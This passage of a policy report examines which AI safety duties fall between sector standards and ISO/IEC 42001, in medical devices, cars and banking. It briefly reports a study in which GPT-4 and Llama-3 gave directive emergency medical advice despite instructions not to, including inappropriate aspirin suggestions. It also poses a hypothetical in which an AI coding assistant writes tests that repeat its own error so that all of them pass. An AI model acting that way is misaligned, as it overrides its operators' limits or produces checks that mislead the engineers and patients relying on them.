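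The supplier could rewrite the model's instructions until the model made fewer errors on the 1,000 records. That would turn the test records into tuning data, so the supplier would need fresh records for the final test. A better solution is to depend less on the model. Hospitals often keep a separate allergy list, which ordinary software could copy onto the page next to the summary. If this caught 15 of the 19 omissions, the remaining four would be cases where the allergy appears only in an old letter. The upper end of the confidence interval would fall to about 1%. The supplier should still confirm this with fresh records, because it designed the solution after looking at these errors.

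Time could be a bigger problem than accuracy. Suppose testing takes a month, the redesign and second test take two, and the notified body needs three months to approve the change. Approval would come after six months, just as the old version disappeared. With only 60 days' notice, the tool would be unavailable for about four months. Hospitals could go back to reading full records, but this would be harder if they had shortened appointments because of the tool.

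To reduce this risk, the supplier can test each new version when it comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice. It can also insist on a notice period longer than its own approval time, recorded in the written agreement under Article 25(4). A third option is to keep a second model ready from another vendor, although that roughly doubles the testing.

A change control plan would help if the notified body accepted it. The supplier's first application would describe how it will replace the model, including the number of test records and the 2% limit. But a notified body may hesitate to approve a model that doesn't exist yet. The X-ray company can say what will change when it retrains its own model, whereas the hospital supplier can describe only the tests, which might miss a kind of error that the old model never made. The plan would be more convincing if it required doctors to read a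 few hundred summaries from each new version and look for errors of any kind.

### Useful evidence or false comfort?

CEPA, a policy research centre, gives the most favourable account of these certificates, calling ISO/IEC 42001 AI's "first global trust mark". It acknowledges that a certificate doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude, but argues that it gives nervous corporate customers valuable evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the certified company manages AI. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure on risk management, data security and privacy.

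This evidence is useful because the hospital supplier could never send its own auditors to every model maker. An audit can check that someone at the vendor is responsible for telling customers about known problems, which makes the supplier more likely to hear of a weakness before it harms a patient. Amazon's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had no findings.

But a certificate hardly helps the supplier choose between the five vendors, because they all have one and, according to Google Cloud, the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. Certification bodies are also careful about what they promise. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management, issued under ISO 9001, notes the limits of checking only samples. It offers no assurance about the certified organisation's performance or immunity from legal obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 audits rely on samples too.

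Multiple certificates can also mislead buyers. The hospital supplier might be certified itself and use a model from Anthropic, which is also certified, through Amazon's certified Bedrock service. A hospital's purchasing department could easily count these as three independent checks, even though none of the auditors would have compared any summaries with patients' records.

Both views are right about different uses of the certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence for the vendor evaluation that ISO 13485 requires. It doesn't belong in the risk file as a reason to lower the estimated probability of a missed allergy, and a notified body should object to that use. A supplier with limited time would learn more from an afternoon of testing the model on 100 real records than from the certificate, and would gain more protection from a contract with a long notice period.

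## Which safety duties does no standard assign?

No standard assigns the five duties in the table. Each company can follow its own standard correctly and still leave the work undone, because it expects someone else to do it. By contrast, the hospital supplier that rents a language model has to test it, because device law makes the supplier responsible for the finished product. Some gaps are meant to be temporary, such as the missing AI requirements in machinery law, which the Commission must add by August 2028, but the five in the table have no such deadline.

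| Duty | Who should do it under sector rules | Who should do it under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a general chatbot's medical answers | The maker, but only if it declares a medical purpose | The maker, in its impact assessment |
| Check code written by an AI tool | The engineers who review and test the code | The organisation, if it adopted the life-cycle controls |
| Check a model at each place that uses it | The device maker, or the bank for its own models | Whoever holds the certificate, if it adopted the monitoring control |
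| Tell a model's maker about a failure | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though the maker may have a channel for reports |
| Make sure the human supervisor has enough time | The hospital, carmaker or bank, mostly by implication | The organisation, as part of providing resources |

### Chatbots that act like medical devices

General chatbots usually come with a notice that they aren't for medical advice, so device law doesn't require their makers to prove that their medical answers are safe. People still ask them for medical advice. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany said they used language models to suggest diagnoses they hadn't thought of and to check their own conclusions. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked chatbot misuse first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according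 to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could stop a chatbot from giving the kind of output that US law regulates as a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, as long as it doesn't direct them. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay within those limits and not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked about five patients, in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. For each patient, they asked about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded for help. They ran each scenario five times, which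 gave 25 answers per model to each request, then repeated everything with 48 examples from official guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4 answers that acted like a device | Llama-3 answers that acted like a device |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

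Adding the examples didn't change the overall rates in the emergencies. The samples are small, so Llama-3's true rate in emergencies could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. Also, five runs of one scenario are not five independent cases. The GPT-4 result is still clear enough.

Weissman and colleagues report that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate. This is hard to accept, because their table of selected answers lists aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The chatbots seem to have acted like medical devices but sometimes given poor advice.

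Both models date from 2024 and are long outdated. Later tests have mostly measured accuracy, which is a different question. Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook*, discuss a comparison on 60 descriptions of patients with rare rheumatic diseases. Four general-purpose models named the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases, compared with 8.9% for three dedicated diagnostic tools. If that holds more widely, doctors have a good reason to prefer the general-purpose models, even though nobody has assessed them for medical use and they missed the exact diagnosis in about two thirds of these cases.

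### What US policy changed in 2026

A chatbot can avoid US device regulation either because its maker declares no medical purpose or because it qualifies for the decision support exemption. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, and it must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the reasons, so a product for patients can't use this exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to products meant for patients or caregivers.

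The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency still treats software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation as a device, but no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new policy also lets some programs calculate risk scores without review. A program may estimate a patient's future risk of a heart problem from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but one that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours still needs review. The emergency answers in the chatbot study would therefore still count as device functions if a company sold a product for that purpose.

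On the same day, the FDA widened its policy on wellness products. It had earlier warned the company WHOOP that a wristband for estimating blood pressure was a medical device. Under the new policy, such a wristband can be a wellness product if, among other conditions, it carries no medical claims and doesn't guide treatment. The wristband may prompt the wearer to see a professional but may not label the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers.

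In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this leaves open which functions are devices in the first place. The law firm thinks a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper proposes no change in policy.

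The parties' replies differ widely. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to exclude tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device from the framework. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations of doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for the safety of these devices. By contrast, *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a test of general models on children's heart tracings, places final responsibility on the treating clinician and institution.

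There are good reasons not to regulate every chatbot as a device. No company could prove a general-purpose model safe for every possible use, and Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that light regulation lets companies offer cheaper services, such as $4 prescription refills. Companies that want to make medical claims can also get clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced what it calls the first FDA-cleared software that lets a language model talk to patients.

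These are reasons to keep chatbots available, but they don't settle who checks the medical answers. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) criticises the FDA for leaving health chatbots unregulated, including ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their health data. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) would regulate models as medical devices if they provide therapy-like functions, regardless of what their makers declare. That rule would be harder to apply, because the same model can act as a therapist in one conversation and give recipes in the next.

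ISO/IEC 42001 does more here than device standards do. Its impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a chatbot maker certified to the standard can hardly ignore people who ask about chest pain. But the maker decides how much testing is enough and doesn't have to publish the result.

### AI tools that write safety software

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, covers AI inside the car but gives no specific guidance on the AI tools engineers use to build it. These tools now write much of the code in ordinary software projects. ISO 26262's rules on software tools long predate this practice, but they also apply to AI coding assistants.

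The engineers first ask whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the car's software or hide one. An error in a coding assistant clearly could. They then rate how likely they are to prevent or detect such an error. Unless they have high confidence in their checks, they must qualify the tool further, for example by validating it or by examining how its maker developed it. At the highest safety level, ASIL D, the standard favours validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard over relying on a good record of past use.

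Qualifying a language model this way would be difficult because it can give different code for the same request, it has no complete specification to validate against, and its vendor may retire the version the engineers tested. Carmakers will therefore usually prefer to rely on their own checks of the code.

Suppose a car's voice system must not turn off the headlights when it is dark, and an assistant writes the program that enforces this requirement. The assistant uses the clock to decide whether it is dark, so the program would let the system turn off the headlights in a tunnel at noon. If engineers write the tests from the requirement, one of them will probably think of a tunnel, but if the assistant writes them, it may rely on the clock again, and every test would pass.

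ISO 26262 covers this case if engineers apply it carefully, because they couldn't justify high confidence in checks that share the tool's mistake. But it has them rate each tool separately for each use. A company could rate the code assistant on the assumption that tests catch its errors, and the test assistant on the assumption that engineers read the code. If code arrives ten times faster, the engineers may no longer read most of it.

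Medical and financial rules have similar gaps. ISO 13485 doesn't specify how a device maker should validate a tool whose output varies. The US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI. Validators would examine a loan model that an AI tool had written, but the guidance gives them no steps for examining the tool.

The usual reply is that the origin of code doesn't matter, because people make mistakes too and the standards already require reviews and tests of their code. This is right as long as the people who check the code work independently of the tool that wrote it. The case for a gap here is also weaker than the case for the other four, because it rests on how the rules work and not on a record of defects.

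### Who checks a model at each hospital?

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan and found that it missed about two thirds of those with sepsis and performed much worse than Epic had reported.

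A common measure for such models is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan result was 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across several outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

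In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
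|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.65 to 0.84 across the four | | | |
| Second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was better at every site, but the third row matters most for a hospital about to install the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. If Emory had copied Michigan's, the model would have caught more cases but sent more false alarms, and neither hospital could have discovered this from the other's results.

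The study probably overstates the model's performance slightly, because doctors were already receiving its alerts, which may have prompted them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed. They didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

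Hospitals and manufacturers each have reasons to leave monitoring to the other. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, since many models are hard to inspect from outside and rural hospitals may lack the staff. It also asks the FDA to exempt decision-support tools from any monitoring standards. If the FDA agreed, hospitals would rely on vendors with no duty to monitor those tools.

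A "locked" model, which doesn't change by itself, can still need monitoring after sale because patients vary. The first Epic model had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, yet its results at the four health systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Manufacturers nevertheless think existing rules are enough. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade association, pointed to the FDA's quality rule, while the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may need no monitoring after sale.

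A narrower version of the manufacturers' argument is more convincing. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy research group, would reserve extra monitoring for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Small hospitals would then not have to test harmless tools, but someone would still have to test the dangerous ones.

In Europe, the AI Act will require the provider to monitor its product after sale and the hospital to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the X-ray tool don't mention a local test, the hospital can comply without one. The provider could require each hospital to test the tool on a few hundred of its own images before using it. If the hospital then wanted a different threshold, the provider would need to have planned for that change in the device's approval.

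Banks have less of a problem, because the bank that runs a loan model also has the data on every branch. Their difficulty is telling a real local weakness from chance. If a bank spreads 60,000 loans evenly over 300 branches and expects 2% to default each year, it should expect four defaults per branch. But chance alone would produce about 15 branches with eight or more, at least twice the expected number, so the bank would need several years of data, or groups of similar branches, to find a real weakness.

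### Does the model's maker ever learn of a failure?

Suppose three products use the same general-purpose model, which sometimes drops the word "not". A hospital's summary tool turns "do not give penicillin" into "give penicillin", and a patient dies. A driver tells the car not to turn off the headlights, but the car turns them off and crashes. A bank's software reads "not overdue" as "overdue", and the bank refuses a loan.

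| Product | Report under EU sector law | Report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summary tool | Its supplier tells the device authority within ten days | None for the death itself |
| Car | The carmaker tells the vehicle authorities if its cars present a serious risk | None |
| Loan software | The bank tells its supervisor only if this counts as a major IT incident, which is unlikely | Only if the refusals broke laws that protect fundamental rights |

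Even once the high-risk rules apply, the summary tool's supplier won't have to report the death a second time, because the EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool made its mistake mainly in the records of one ethnic group, the supplier might have to send a second report, possibly to a different authority. The article doesn't apply to the car, because vehicles are in Section B.

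The limit for devices avoids duplicate work, but it splits information about one model among several authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* confirms that the draft addresses this overlap. But coordination between authorities would inform the model's maker only if one of them passed the report on.

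None of the reports in the table has to go to the model's maker. The AI Act's rule on written agreements for high-risk AI requires the maker to inform the company that builds the product, but it doesn't require that company to send information back.

Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents themselves. The draft guidance treats this as a separate reporting channel, according to the training company AI CERTs. But a maker usually can't tell from the text passing through its servers that a patient later died, so it wouldn't know to report the death.

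Suppose 40 products use the model, and each product's maker hears of two cases a year in which the model dropped a negative. Each maker could reasonably treat these as isolated mistakes and add a check to its own software. Only someone with all 80 reports would suspect the model, and the other 39 makers would learn nothing from one maker's repair.

The United States has a similar problem. Its incident reports for medical devices record malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but the American Hospital Association notes that they lack details on risks specific to AI, such as a shift between the training data and real patients. The FDA's August 2026 paper suggests that makers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to refer to in their applications. That would help the agency understand the model, but the information would again come from the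 model's maker. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own, which comes closer to solving the problem.

The model's maker will often hear about a failure anyway. A company that finds a serious fault wants its supplier to fix it, and ISO 13485 requires a device maker to raise the matter if a purchased component doesn't meet its specification. ISO/IEC 42001 also has an optional control on giving people a way to report harm. These channels work best for obvious faults. If the specification said only "summarises medical records", the hospital supplier might conclude that the model had met it and that the fault lay in its own testing.

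A simple remedy would be for each contract to require the product's maker to report safety failures to the model's maker, and the model's maker to warn its other customers. Reports could usually protect patients' privacy by including a short invented text that triggers the same error, in place of patients' records.

### One supervisor, counted several times

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which shows how a system can come to depend on one person.

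The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system. It was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. The system kept tracking her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The design also prevented emergency braking to soften the impact, and relied on the operator to step in.

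Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could have been another safeguard, but Uber disabled them when its own system was driving. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone and looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had removed other safeguards and relied on the operator to stay attentive, which people are known to do badly. It later made Volvo's braking system available again while its own system was driving.

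Hospitals could build up the same dependence without anyone removing a safeguard. The maker of the X-ray tool lowers its risk estimate because a radiologist reads every image within an hour. The supplier of the summary tool counts on a doctor to check each page. The hospital names a staff member to oversee each system under the AI Act and someone responsible for its AI under ISO/IEC 42001. On a night shift, one radiologist could fill all these roles. If the suppliers of six tools each count on ten minutes of that radiologist's attention an hour, no time is left for reading X-rays.

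Counting the same person twice also makes the estimated risk too low. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs and a radiologist catches nine of every ten misses in time, leaving 0.5% that are not caught in time. If the maker's file counts this check, and the hospital then adds "review by a radiologist" as a further safeguard with the same success rate, the hospital's estimate falls to 0.05%. But only one radiologist reads the image, and only once, so the true rate is still 0.5%, ten times the estimate.

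Alerts make this worse. Staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts from Epic's second model to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. A nurse who has dismissed 30 false alarms may also dismiss the real one, and the manufacturer of the next tool cannot know how many alerts that nurse already receives.

Regulators and standards bodies recognise part of the problem. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and hospitals will have to give those people training, authority and support. ISO 26262 requires engineers to justify any assumption that the driver can avoid harm. When the FDA judges whether a doctor can really review a software recommendation, it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

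All these rules deal with one product at a time. Only the hospital knows how many systems depend on its radiologist, and a management-system standard could help here. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires an organisation to provide enough resources and competent people. A hospital could use its list of AI systems to record who supervises each one, how many alerts that person gets and how much supervision time each manufacturer assumes. The standard doesn't explicitly require the hospital to add up these demands, so an auditor might never ask for the total.

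### Has a conflict between standards caused an accident?

Neither the Tempe investigation nor the sepsis studies traced any harm to a conflict between a horizontal standard and a sector standard. ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't have contributed to the Tempe crash, because it came out more than five years later. The idea that such a conflict could injure someone therefore rests on analogy.

The Uber case is a closer analogy for missing duties than for contradictory ones, because Uber didn't have to choose between incompatible rules. It had several possible safeguards but relied mostly on the operator, without making sure the operator could do the job. A hospital, a device maker and a model vendor could together produce the same result, even if each was certified and followed its own standard.

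The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that conflicts are harmless. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and reports of malfunctions, injuries or deaths don't show which standards the company was following. To find such a case, an investigator would have to ask where each safeguard came from, who was supposed to operate it, and whether that person had been told to.
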